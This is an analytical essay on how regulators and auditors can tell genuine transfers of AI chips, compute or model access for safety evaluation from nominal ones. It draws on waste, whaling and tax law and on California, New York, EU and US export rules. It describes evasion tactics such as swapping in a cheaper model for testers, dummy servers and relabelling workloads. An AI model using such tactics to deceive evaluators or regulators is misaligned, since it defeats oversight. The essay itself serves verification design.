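# Verifying whether transfers of AI compute or models for safety testing or deployment are genuine

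## What is transferred, and how a transfer can be nominal

AI companies and governments often hand computing power or trained models to someone else. For example, a laboratory lets outside testers query an unreleased model, or a chip maker ships processors to a foreign data centre. Both are transfers, as is a company's decision to move its own chips from one purpose to another. The provider is the party that hands something over, and the recipient is the party that the provider says receives it. The declared purpose is usually testing (finding out whether a model is dangerous) or deployment (using chips or a model to serve users).

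A transfer is genuine when the declared compute or model reaches the recipient, and the recipient can use it for the declared purpose and does so. A nominal transfer meets the paperwork requirements but fails at least one of these conditions. The verifier, meaning the party that has to tell the two apart, such as a regulator, an auditor or another state, has no settled legal test to apply.

Transferring compute or a model and proving that the transfer happened are separate technical problems. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) lists providing compute and opening models to outsiders under access, and establishing a chip's location, the job it is running and a model's properties under verification.

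### Training, running and counting

A large AI model consists mostly of weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns an input into an output. During training, a computer processes a huge body of data and repeatedly adjusts the weights. Running the model, called inference, uses the weights to produce answers without changing them. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that one training run takes far more computing than one answer, but that running models for their many users already used most AI compute when they wrote. Both training and inference take place in large data centres full of specialised chips, so an observer can't tell which is happening just from seeing that the chips are busy. A workload is a single job on the chips, such as training a model, running one for customers or testing one.

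The size of a workload is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is one addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. California's law on the most powerful models covers only those whose training took more than 10^26 operations, according to the text in AGORA, an archive of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025). A simpler unit is the chip-hour, which is one chip running for one hour. Anyone who knows the chip's speed can convert between the two. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) uses 1.98 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second as the peak speed of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip. At that speed, one chip performs about 7 × 10^18 operations in an hour, and 10^26 operations take some 14 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for 58 days. Real jobs take longer because they run below peak speed.

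Chip-hours suit a verifier because chips are physical. As Sastry and colleagues stress, people can count chips, track them and keep them from others, whereas data and trained models are easy to copy. Compute accounting builds on this. The verifier adds up all the chip-hours a party could have used and compares the total with the workloads the party declares. Money is a poorer measure because costs change quickly. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), citing Stanford's AI Index, reports that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. A promise of a million dollars in computing credits is therefore hard to interpret without a date and a price list.

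### What changes hands

Physical chips are transferred by shipping them, usually already installed in servers. The recipient then possesses the chips and decides what runs on them. The seller keeps its contractual rights and any controls built into the hardware or its software, but it ordinarily cannot see the workloads.

Renting out computing time transfers no hardware. The recipient gets an account on machines that stay in the provider's data centre, and the provider can meter the use, slow it down or close the account. Cloud credits are only a balance that the recipient can spend on computing time or leave unspent. Computing time is easy to rent across borders. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites data from the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, suggesting that remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end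 of 2026.

A provider can nominally transfer a model while keeping it on its own systems. Under query access, or black-box access, the recipient sends inputs and reads outputs but cannot see the weights or the computation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes this as typical of most current outside evaluations. The provider still controls nearly everything, including which version of the model answers, which filters are applied and how many queries are accepted.

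*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two levels of deeper access. With grey-box access, testers can see, for example, the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words, and they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own data. White-box access also lets them see and alter all of the model's internal states. Even white-box access does not require the provider to hand over the model's weights. The provider can offer the tools through an interface that keeps the weights on its own servers, or it can bring testers on site, for instance as embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors working inside the company with some of the access that its staff have.

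In the fullest transfer of a model, the provider gives the recipient a copy of the weights and keeps the original. The recipient needs more than the weights to use the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines an open-weight model as one that comes with the complete weights, the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model reads), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. A recipient who has all of these can adapt the model locally and remove its safety guardrails, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out, and the provider cannot switch the model off.

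A recipient of model weights may still lack the hardware to run them. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which models need far more computing each time someone uses them. Running a model at the scale of today's leading services would then cost much more than training it, and free weights would be worth much less to a recipient without chips.

A transfer can also take place inside one company, such as when managers move chip-hours from serving customers to safety research. The company is then both provider and recipient, and it keeps control of everything, including the records.

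### Why the label matters

How a provider describes a transfer can determine which rules apply. In California, giving a model to a third party primarily for evaluation does not count as deploying it. A US export rule on rented compute, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released in November 2026, also has an exemption based on purpose. Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide a large amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of chip speed, or about 750 H100 chips according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that online shops and social networks use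 to choose what to show each user. A data centre with a large Chinese customer therefore has an incentive to describe that customer's workload as a recommender system.

The Bureau anticipated some relabelling of customers. According to the law firm Katten's summary, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the licence requirement extends to intermediaries that train or provide models for a company in a restricted country. If a data centre refuses to give information about its customers, the Bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. These provisions deal with who gets the computing time, but the recommender exemption depends on what the customer does with it, which is harder to establish.

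A licence can also depend on the exporter's declarations. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) began reviewing exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. The exporter must certify, among other things, that the recipient has demonstrated sufficient security procedures and that an independent third party in the United States tests the chips' performance. The performance test does not show what the chips will be used for.

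Where no law applies, the reward may be credit for keeping a promise, such as OpenAI's 2023 pledge to give safety research a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Baker and colleagues write that leading AI companies have in some cases fallen short of commitments to invest in safety. Outsiders have trouble noticing such a shortfall because no visible delivery was ever due.

### Four ways to be nominal

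A transfer can fail in four ways. The examples are invented.

1. The thing never arrives, or it does not stay. Servers reach the declared data centre and travel on to another country, and dummy servers stand in their place when the inspector comes.
2. Something else comes in its place. A provider tells testers that they are querying its strongest model and connects them to a smaller one that is cheaper to run.
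3. The thing arrives, but the recipient cannot use it freely or in time. A testing institute gets its log-in three days before the model's release, with a query limit that would stretch its tests over a month.
4. The recipient uses it for another purpose. A company obtains computing time for an online shop's recommendations and trains a language model with it.

These scenarios are all plausible. The November rule requires new licences for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because the Bureau sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. Baker and colleagues give model substitution, the practice of swapping in a cheaper model, as an example of what verification would have to rule out. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only one week of access. The European Union's code of practice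 for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. A short window limits what the provider can fairly say the evaluation covered, but it does not prove that the transfer was nominal, since evaluators can still find obvious vulnerabilities in a week.

The most likely failure depends on what is being transferred. Chips can be shipped on to someone else. Substituting a different model is easiest under query access, because the recipient sees only outputs and the provider decides what produces them. Rented computing time is easy for the recipient to misuse, because the provider may know how many chips are running but not what the customer's code does. A copy of the weights can be authentic and still go unused because the recipient lacks the chips to run it.

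The four failures also require different evidence, so it is best to check for them one at a time. To confirm arrival, a verifier needs proof that the chips exist and are at the declared location. To rule out substitution, it has to compare the model the recipient has with the declared one. Dates, permissions and query limits show whether the recipient could use what it received, and workload records are evidence of whether the use matched the declared purpose. Passing one check does not make up for failing another, so a transfer is still nominal if real chips are at the declared location but run the wrong workloads.

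### Small, failed and nominal transfers

A small transfer can be genuine. If a company declares that it will lend a university 50 chips, delivers them, and the university uses them as agreed, the transfer is genuine. If 50 chips is too few, the problem is with the promise or the rule that set the amount. Size affects whether a transfer is genuine when the company delivers fewer chips than it declared. A company that declares 500 chips and delivers 50 has made a genuine transfer of 50 and a nominal transfer of 450.

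A transfer can be genuine even when its results are disappointing. Testers may use their access fully and find nothing alarming, or a hospital may install a model, try it for six months and drop it. In both cases the recipient used the declared compute or model for the declared purpose. Requiring success would punish honest experiments and encourage recipients to report successes that did not happen.

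Cases of delay and accident are less clear. Suppose that nobody has cheated, but chips sit unused in crates because the power company is late with the connection. The verifier should compare the facts with what the parties are claiming at the time. If they describe the chips as "delivered, not yet in use", the description is accurate and the transfer is in progress. If the provider is already collecting credit for deployment, the transfer is nominal for now, whatever the provider intended. Substitution can also happen without bad faith. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during a 20-day evaluation before release that the version tested is too different from the released product. Intent matters for penalties, but the verifier first has to find out what happened.

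### Hashes and secure hardware

Much of the proposed technical evidence relies on two tools, the first of which is the cryptographic hash. This is a short string of characters that a public formula computes from a file of any size. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single character gives a completely different one, and nobody can in practice construct a second file with the same hash. A provider can therefore publish the hash of a model's weights without revealing the weights. A recipient who later gets the file can compute its hash, and if the two match, the file is the one the provider committed to. The hash does not show whether the provider committed to the right file, or which model is answering queries on a remote server.

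Hashes can also help a verifier draw samples from records that it may not read. Baker and colleagues suggest that a company hand over hashes of its usage data and let the verifier pick at random which records the company must keep for later analysis. The verifier should choose because, if the rule were to keep every record whose hash falls within a certain range, a dishonest company could make tiny changes to harmless records until their hashes fell within it, and the sample would still look random.

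Secure hardware is the other tool. Secure boot allows a chip to start up only with approved software. Confidential computing runs code and data in a sealed part of the chip that even the machine's owner should be unable to read. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed statement about which chip, code or model is running. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's brief *Verification of Frontier AI* describes how a developer and an evaluator could use confidential computing together. Both inspect the test code, the developer supplies the model, the evaluator supplies the questions, and each side learns only the final result. The Board adds that this secrecy would probably not hold against every state-level attacker. Baker and colleagues expect that parties will be able to get around hardware-based checks until research on them has advanced substantially.

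## How other fields of law tell genuine activity from sham

Hashes and secure hardware can supply evidence, but a verifier also needs a standard for judging it. Other fields of law offer such standards because any exemption gives people a reason to claim it for activities it wasn't meant to cover. US hazardous-waste law has to distinguish recycling from disposal, and US tax law distinguishes real business deals from deals that only lower a tax bill. The International Court of Justice had to decide whether Japan was killing whales for science. The recycling rules and the whaling judgment use legitimacy tests, which weigh several factors to decide whether an activity is what its operator calls it, while the tax test has two conditions.

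### Recycling or disposal

In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) regulates hazardous waste from the factory that produces it to its final disposal. Its authority under the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 covers only discarded material. Several exclusions exempt material for recycling from the hazardous-waste rules, so a factory can save a lot of money if its dirty solvent qualifies. EPA's *Revisions to the Definition of Solid Waste Final Rule Compilations* (2010), a collection of the agency's past explanations, points out that this saving tempts some firms to call disposal recycling, a practice the agency calls sham recycling.

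The way recyclers are paid adds to the temptation. A manufacturer normally pays for its raw materials, but firms with hazardous leftovers typically pay a recycler to take them away. The recycler earns its fee when the material arrives, whether or not it makes a product. One firm in the EPA compilation mixed dust from steel furnaces with agricultural lime and sold the mix as a crop nutrient. It lost its customers but kept accepting dust, taking in more than 60,000 tons in about seven months and piling it on the ground in heaps up to 30 feet high. EPA regarded the early recycling as legitimate and the later stockpiling as a sham, although the firm's stated business had not changed.

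For years EPA relied mainly on guidance, especially a 1989 memo by Sylvia Lowrance, the head of its solid waste office. *Reengineering RCRA* (Sweeney, 1996) reproduces the memo's questions, which include whether the recycler has a contract to sell its product and whether it earns most of its revenue from sales or from charging to take waste. In 2008 EPA condensed more than a dozen such questions into four factors. The current text, 40 CFR 260.43, appears under *Legitimate recycling of hazardous secondary materials* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The examples of failure below come from EPA's *Legitimate Hazardous Waste Recycling*.

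1. Usefulness: the material contributes something to the recycling process or its product, for example as an ingredient or as a substitute for a commercial product. A firm fails if it mixes metal sludge into concrete that is no better for it.
2. Value: the process yields something that the recycler sells, or that the recycler or the original factory uses in place of a commercial product or as an industrial ingredient. A firm fails if it makes building blocks that nobody wants and uses them to build a warehouse for the material it cannot sell.
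3. Handling: everyone who controls the material treats it as a valuable commodity, with at least as much care as a comparable raw material. If no comparable raw material exists, they must keep it contained. A leaking pond fails if a firm would store the raw material in a sound tank.
4. Contamination: the product does not contain significantly more hazardous substances than comparable products, or have hazardous properties that they lack.

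Recycling must meet the criteria for usefulness, value and handling to count as legitimate. A firm must also consider contamination, but recycling can still be legitimate when the product fails that criterion, for instance because the toxic substances in it cannot reach anyone.

### The 75 per cent rule

A firm that has not yet recycled anything has no process or product to examine. It can fill a yard with hazardous material and promise to recycle it later. EPA calls this speculative accumulation and adopted a rule against it in 1985. In a passage reproduced on NMFRC, a website for the metal-finishing industry, the agency explained that the rule brings material back under regulation if it escaped regulation because it was to be recycled later and the firm then accumulates too much of it.

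Under the eCFR's *Purpose and scope*, a firm must show that its material is potentially recyclable and that it has a feasible means of recycling it. Each calendar year, it must also recycle, or transfer to a different site for recycling, at least 75 per cent of the amount it held on 1 January. It must label each storage unit with the date when accumulation began, or keep an equivalent log. The percentage applies separately to each type of material that the firm recycles in the same way, so recycling more of one type cannot make up for a shortfall in another.

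The 75 per cent requirement leaves room for delay because it applies to the stock at the start of the year. EPA once concluded for this reason that a plant that had stored sludge and recycled none of it by the end of 1991 had not broken the rule. Material that arrives on 2 January can therefore sit for almost two years before the deadline. A transfer to another site also counts towards the 75 per cent, even if nobody has recycled the material yet. A firm with a good reason for missing the target can ask for a variance, which lasts one year and is renewable. The decision depends on such matters as why the stock built up and whether contracts or past practice make recycling likely, according to the regulation as reproduced by J. J. Keller Compliance Network, a compliance publisher.

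### What the court struck down in 2017

Under the 2008 rule, only usefulness and value were mandatory, and the four factors applied only to the exclusions EPA was then introducing. EPA's *Definition of Solid Waste* (2015) made all four factors mandatory for every recycling exclusion and required firms that recycled their own material to notify regulators and document that the recycling was legitimate. Industry groups sued, and in *American Petroleum Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (862 F.3d 50, 2017), the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit kept the mandatory handling factor but struck down the mandatory contamination factor and a requirement that outside recyclers get official approval in advance.

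The court's reason for keeping the handling factor gives a useful rule for designing such tests. An agency may require conduct if its absence would logically suggest a sham. Firms look after materials they intend to use, so neglect is evidence of a sham. EPA's requirements were also modest. A heap on the ground could count as contained if it met certain conditions, and a log could replace a label where labeling was impractical.

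Contamination was a weaker sign of a sham. Where a comparable product existed, the 2015 rule required the levels of hazardous substances in the recycled product to be "comparable to or lower than" those in the comparable one. The court said that removing the last few parts per million can be expensive, and that a useful product does not become discarded waste because it contains slightly more of an impurity. EPA had added an exception for products that posed no significant risk, but to use it a firm had to document its reasons, notify regulators and keep the papers for three years after the recycling ended. If the firm missed any of these steps, the rule treated even a legitimate product as a sham. The court objected that "Paperwork is not alchemy." It accepted that an agency can put the burden of proof on a firm, but only for materials that one would reasonably expect to be waste unless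 the firm showed otherwise.

The approval requirement concerned transfers. Since 2008 a factory had been able to send material to a recycler without a hazardous-waste permit, provided that it first made reasonable efforts to investigate the recycler. It had to satisfy itself that the recycler

- used a legitimate process,
- had notified regulators of its operations and its financial stability,
- had no recent enforcement action against it,
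- had the skill and equipment for the job, and
- could dispose properly of what was left over.

In 2015 EPA moved this judgement from the factory to regulators, who had to approve any recycler that lacked a permit before it could take the material.

EPA's main evidence was a study of 250 cases in which recycling had caused environmental damage, 238 of them at outside recyclers. The court replied that a count of failures does not give a failure rate. If outside recyclers handled 95 per cent of all recycling, they would account for about 238 of the 250 cases even if they were no more dangerous than anyone else. A second study argued that recyclers who earn their income from fees for accepting material have an incentive to let it pile up, but it lacked the data to test this. EPA said it had nothing better because most recyclers had no duty to notify it of what they did. A milder rule requiring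 only reports might have produced the records EPA lacked when it tried to justify its strict rule.

One of the three judges dissented in part from the ruling and saw nothing wrong with the procedure for the contamination exception. Sullivan (2019), in *The D.C. Circuit Takes a Wrong Turn*, argues that the court abandoned its usual deference to the agency's expertise and that the 2015 rule should have survived. The ruling also depended on the limits of EPA's powers, because the agency may regulate only discarded material and so could not treat a missing form as proof that material had been discarded. A legislature that grants an exemption has more freedom to make reporting a condition of it.

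After the court modified its order in March 2018, EPA's *Response to Vacatur of Certain Provisions of the Definition of Solid Waste* (2018) revised the regulations to match. The factors still apply to every recycling exclusion, and handling is still mandatory, but firms again need only consider contamination. EPA removed the approval requirement and restored the duty to make reasonable efforts, along with the 2015 rules on containment and emergency preparedness, which the court had upheld.

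### Whaling for research

The 1946 whaling convention allows a member state to issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", on whatever conditions the state thinks fit. This exemption became much more valuable after 1982, when the convention's members adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan began a research programme in the Antarctic in 1987 and replaced it in 2005 with a larger one called JARPA II. Australia sued in 2010, and in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) the International Court of Justice held by twelve votes to four that the JARPA II permits did not qualify for the exemption.

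The judges found by thirteen votes to three that Japan had met the convention's procedural rules, since it had submitted its research plan for review before issuing the first permit and the plan contained the required information. Australia had proposed four marks of scientific research, among them peer review and achievable objectives, but the Court declined to adopt them or to write its own definition. It accepted that JARPA II involved activities that one could broadly call scientific research, and asked whether the killing was *for the purposes of* that research.

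To answer this, the Court compared the programme with Japan's own stated aims. It asked whether the design and implementation were reasonable in relation to achieving those aims, and left the merit of the aims to scientists. According to the summary published by the International Court of Justice, the relevant elements may include:

- the decision to use lethal methods,
- the scale on which the programme uses them,
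- the method for choosing sample sizes,
- the difference between the target and the actual catch,
- the programme's time frame,
- its scientific output, and
- its coordination with related research.

The catch figures were far from the plan.

| Species | Annual target | Actual catch |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke whale | 850, plus or minus 10 per cent | 853 in 2005–06; about 450 a year on average; 103 in 2012–13 |
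| Fin whale | 50, after two trial years with a target of 10 | 18 in the first seven seasons together |
| Humpback whale | 50, after two trial years with a target of zero | None |

Japan's catch targets were hard to explain. Its plan said that researchers needed at least 131 whales of each species a year to detect a particular change in the age of sexual maturity, yet it set the targets for fin and humpback whales at 50 each. Japan's own expert testified that a random sample of fin whales was impossible, because most lived north of the research area and the ships could take only the smaller ones on board. For minke whales, Japan combined the sample sizes for six research questions but gave substantial reasons for only one of them. Its choices kept leading to a total of about 850 minke whales, which the Court thought supported Australia's argument that Japan had started from the total and worked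 backwards.

Japan blamed the low catches on sabotage by anti-whaling activists and on a fire aboard its factory ship. The judges considered it plausible that sabotage had reduced some catches, but Japan had caught only 505 and 551 minke whales in the two seasons before the incidents it described. Japan also had not revised its aims or targets in response to the shortfall. Instead it said that the smaller catch could still yield meaningful results, which made it harder to see why the programme needed 850 whales a year. After killing about 3,600 minke whales, Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers, which were based on whales from the programme's feasibility study and were unrelated to the programme's objectives.

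None of these findings was decisive alone. For example, the convention permits the sale of meat from research whaling, and the Court said that selling it to fund research would not by itself disqualify a programme, but killing more whales than the research needs in order to raise money would. Abraham, one of the four dissenters, wrote in *Dissenting opinion of Judge Abraham* that the majority had found that Japan had not genuinely conducted the programme for research. The majority more cautiously concluded that the evidence did not establish that the programme's design and implementation were reasonable for its stated aims, a type of conclusion that a verifier can reach without accusing anyone of lying.

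### Economic substance in tax law

A taxpayer can follow every provision of the tax code and still lose the benefit of a deal that does nothing except reduce tax. US courts developed this principle, the economic substance doctrine, over several decades, and Congress wrote it into section 7701(o) of the Internal Revenue Code in 2010. A transaction to which the doctrine is relevant has economic substance only if it meets two conditions:

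1. It changes the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effects on federal income tax.
2. The taxpayer has a substantial purpose for entering into it, apart from those same effects.

Lawyers call these the objective and subjective prongs. Before 2010 some courts accepted a transaction that satisfied either one, but the statute requires both. If the taxpayer relies on a possible profit, the present value of the expected pre-tax profit must be substantial in relation to the present value of the expected tax benefit. If a deal is expected to earn $10,000 before tax and save $1 million in tax, the profit is 1 per cent of the saving and would be very unlikely to count. However, the statute sets no minimum percentage, and it leaves courts to decide from earlier case law when the doctrine is relevant.

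The Supreme Court's 1960 decision in *Knetsch v. United States* illustrates the objective prong. Karl Knetsch bought savings bonds for about $4 million from an insurance company. He paid $4,000 in cash and borrowed the rest from the same company, at a higher interest rate than the bonds earned. Each year he borrowed back nearly all the growth in their value. Over two years he paid the company $294,570, received $203,000 back as loans and claimed large deductions for interest. On paper the bonds would one day pay him $90,171 a month, but after his borrowing, the value left in them would have supported only about $43 a month. The Court called the arrangement a sham. It expressly put aside the lower court's finding about his motive, because the payments showed that he stood to gain nothing of substance except a deduction.

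Under the 2010 statute, a taxpayer whose deal lacks economic substance owes a penalty of 20 per cent of the unpaid tax, or 40 per cent if the tax return did not adequately disclose the relevant facts. Good faith is no defence. Failing to disclose therefore raises the penalty for a sham but does not make a real transaction count as one. Under EPA's 2015 contamination rule, by contrast, a failure to disclose could make a genuine activity count as a sham.

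### How the tests differ

| | Recycling | Research whaling | Economic substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does intent need proof? | No factor asks for it | No; officials' motives do not settle the matter | Yes; a substantial non-tax purpose |
| Is every factor mandatory? | Three of the four | None; the Court weighs them together | Both conditions are |
| Who bears the burden? | The firm that claims the exemption | The state that issued the permits has to explain them | Usually the taxpayer |
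| What records are there? | Stocks, logs, contracts, equipment | Research plan, permits, catch figures, papers | Contracts, payments, forecasts, correspondence |

Intent is the hardest of these points to establish, and a party that expects to be judged on its purpose can put a suitable one in its records. The recycling and whaling tests rely on conduct instead. EPA defended its rules on preparing for fires and explosions partly by arguing that a firm that intends to use a material will try not to lose it, and the D.C. Circuit agreed that this was a reasonable check on intent. Statements of motive can still be useful evidence. In 2012 the head of Japan's Fisheries Agency said that the Antarctic programme, JARPA II, was necessary for a stable supply of minke whale meat. Japan had argued that research whaling, unlike commercial whaling, also takes species of little value. The International Court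 of Justice used the remark to reject that argument, since JARPA II caught almost nothing but minke whales, but did not treat it as proof of a commercial purpose.

Making a factor mandatory simplifies enforcement, because failing it is enough to reject a claim. But a badly chosen mandatory factor will also exclude honest parties, as the contamination factor did. Weighing factors together avoids this, but then a verifier has to explain why the weak points together indicate a sham. To rule against Japan, the Court had to compare two research plans and seven seasons of catches in detail.

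The three fields differ less on the burden of proof. Under each test, the party that runs the activity is expected to explain it, because that party knows the most about it. Under US waste rules, a firm that claims an exemption in an enforcement case must show, with documents such as contracts, that a market or use for the material exists. A firm that says it is recycling must also show that it has the equipment to do so. In the whaling case, Japan's failure to explain its choices counted against it. Its research plan did not say why it used a six-year period to calculate the sample size for minke whales and a twelve-year period for the other two species, and Japan's lawyers gave more than one explanation in court.

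All of this worked because the activities left traces that an outsider could see or count. A 30-foot heap of dust is hard to hide, and the customer list shows that nobody is buying the product. Whales brought on board can be counted, and so can published papers. Knetsch's loans and repayments were in the insurer's books. Computing leaves fewer such traces. Even physical traces help little if nobody has to record them, as EPA discovered when the court asked how often outside recyclers discarded material.

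### Factors or bright lines

The usual objection to tests with several factors is that their results are unpredictable. Sweeney complained that US law left it unclear when a material becomes waste, and proposed a matrix of risks and management practices that would draw a clear line between real and sham recycling. The whaling judgment is open to a similar complaint. Four of the sixteen judges disagreed with the result after studying the same record as the others, and a government planning a new programme would learn from the judgment what to justify but not how many whales it could take. Tax advisers have the same difficulty with words such as "meaningful" and "substantial". This uncertainty mainly harms honest parties, who may give up a worthwhile activity because they cannot be sure it will qualify.

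Uncertainty can keep people from using an exemption. In almost seven years, no firm used the 2008 option of investigating a recycler that had no permit. The industry groups told the court that firms had held back because EPA was already considering repeal. Those firms doubted whether the rule would last, not how to apply its factors, but a firm deciding whether to build a business on an exemption has to worry about both.

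The objection to a bright-line rule is that it shows a cheat exactly what to do. EPA excludes fertiliser made from recycled zinc from its waste rules if the product stays within numerical limits for five heavy metals and for dioxins. A firm could meet every limit with a waste that contains almost no zinc and spread it on fields as fertiliser. The EPA compilation uses this example to explain why the recycling must also be legitimate, since the limits restrict contaminants but don't test whether the material is useful. Similarly, Japan met the procedural requirements of the whaling convention, and Knetsch had signed contracts for every loan.

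The reply is persuasive when the verifier has enough information to apply the factors. Without good records, a flexible test gives the party with the information more room to argue, and a fixed number may be better even if some people exploit it. US recycling law uses both. An honest firm knows from the 75 per cent rule how quickly it has to move its stock, and regulators can use the four factors to catch a firm that meets the deadline by turning the stock into blocks that nobody wants.

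## Writing a legitimacy test for AI transfers

Under some AI laws, a duty already depends on why someone transfers a model or chip. None of these laws includes a test as detailed as those for recycling and research whaling, so a verifier has to work out what would count as proof.

### California's exclusion for evaluation

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires the developer of a very powerful model to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys the model. Under the text in AGORA, deploying means giving outsiders the model "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", but not giving them access "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model".

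This exclusion makes sense because outside evaluators need the model before the developer can report on their involvement. A large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, has to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and state how far outside evaluators took part. If giving them the model counted as deployment, the report would be due before the tests it has to describe.

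The exclusion suspends the duty to publish a transparency report. SB 53's other main duties, such as publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents, apply whether or not the developer has deployed the model. A developer that falsely labels its first customers as evaluators can therefore delay the report, letting them use the model before it publishes the model's intended uses, restrictions or risk assessments. The statute sets no limit on how long an evaluation may last.

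SB 53 gives no method for determining the primary purpose. It defines "property" but not "primary purpose" or "third party", and it doesn't specify whose purpose counts. The wording suggests the developer's, since the developer makes the model available, but an outsider can observe the recipient's use far more easily than the developer's intentions.

Suppose that a developer gives a bank early access "for evaluation". In the first month the bank sends a million queries, of which 40,000 (4 per cent) come from test scripts and 960,000 from its customer-service desk. In a similar setting, the US Bureau of Industry and Security treats a company as the primary remote user of a data centre if it takes more than 50 per cent of the total compute, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a law firm's summary of the November 2026 export rule. A 50 per cent threshold would class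 the bank as a customer. The count is only evidence, though, because the bank might answer that its customer-service desk was the trial, and a short test for dangerous capabilities can be the whole reason for access even if it takes few queries.

The developer would risk little by calling a customer an evaluator. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, about how the developer manages it and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. Mislabeling a customer does not obviously fall into any of these categories. Even a clear violation carries a penalty of at most $1 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

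Another part of California's statute requires the state's Department of Technology to review certain definitions every year from 2027 and aim for versions that people other than the developer can verify. The review covers "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "deploy".

### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act uses the same definition of "deploy" and the same exclusion (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). This version of the act replaced the one the governor signed in December 2025. She signed the new version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026).

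New York's law differs from California's in three relevant ways. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement about its identity, offices and owners, so it can't avoid that duty by calling a transfer an evaluation. The Act also exempts accredited universities in the state, but only to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. Finally, a new office in the Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the Act and consider further reporting requirements, so it could specify what evidence of a primary purpose it expects without waiting for the legislature.

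Article 2(8) of the European Union's AI Act, in AGORA's copy, excludes research, testing and development from the Act if they take place before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the bank's trial on real customers would probably not qualify. A test based on timing is easier to verify than one based on purpose, because the verifier only needs to know whether the model is in service.

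The date can still be disputed when a company uses its own unreleased model. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that one can read the Act as applying once a company deploys a system internally. On that reading, a developer ends the testing phase when it gives a new model to its own programmers for everyday work, even if no customer has seen it.

Another exclusion in the Act, Article 2(6), does depend on purpose. It covers systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the exceptions for scientific research do not fit how AI researchers now work, and calls for changes to give them more legal certainty.

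The November 2026 export rule is about as strict. Its exemption for recommender systems applies only to tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" for ranking, filtering or suggesting things to users, according to Holland & Knight, and claiming it requires submitting an online report.

| Rule | Wording | What defeats the claim |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Primary purpose of developing or evaluating the model | Another purpose that outweighs these |
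| EU AI Act, Article 2(8) | Before market release or putting into service | An earlier release, or testing in real-world conditions |
| EU AI Act, Article 2(6) | Sole purpose of scientific research and development | Any other purpose |
| US export rule, November 2026 | Exclusively designed and used as a recommender system | Any other design or use |

A claim that chips are used "exclusively" for recommender systems is easier to check than a claim that this is their "primary" use. A single language-model training job is enough to reject the "exclusively" claim, so an inspector can look at a random sample of jobs and may need to find only one violation. To check a "primary" claim, the inspector has to estimate how all the use divides up. The drawback of the strict wording is that trivial departures also count as violations, such as when an engineer borrows an idle chip for an afternoon.

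### Export licences for H200 chips

The US export rule of January 2026 asks for much more evidence before the transfer. It covers Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips when an exporter sends them from the United States to China or Macau. To have its licence application judged case by case, the exporter must do nine things, according to the text in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal:

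1. State how many units it has shipped to US customers, and give the chip's performance figures with an explanation of any changes since launch.
2. Show that the export will not delay US customers' orders or divert factory capacity from chips meant for them.
3. Show that the total processing performance exported to China and Macau is at most half of what US customers have received in the same product.
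4. Confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-of-mass-destruction use, that no blacklisted party takes part in the deal, and that no prohibited party will get remote access.
5. Submit a description of how the recipient screens its own customers.
6. List the intended remote users based in China or seven other jurisdictions, or owned by companies based there.
7. If the recipient rents out computing time, verify that it will respect the limits in item 4, will not pass model weights trained on the chips to undisclosed users without permission, and will not give prohibited parties remote access to algorithms trained on them.
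8. Describe the recipient's physical security.
9. Confirm that an independent laboratory will review every shipment before export, and name the laboratory.

The conditions for the laboratory are strict. It must

- have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there, and be free of control by companies from China and other restricted countries,
- have no ownership or financial stake in the exporter, the recipient or any other party to the deal,
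- gain nothing from the export except its testing fee, and
- have the expertise to confirm the chip's processing speed, memory and connection speeds.

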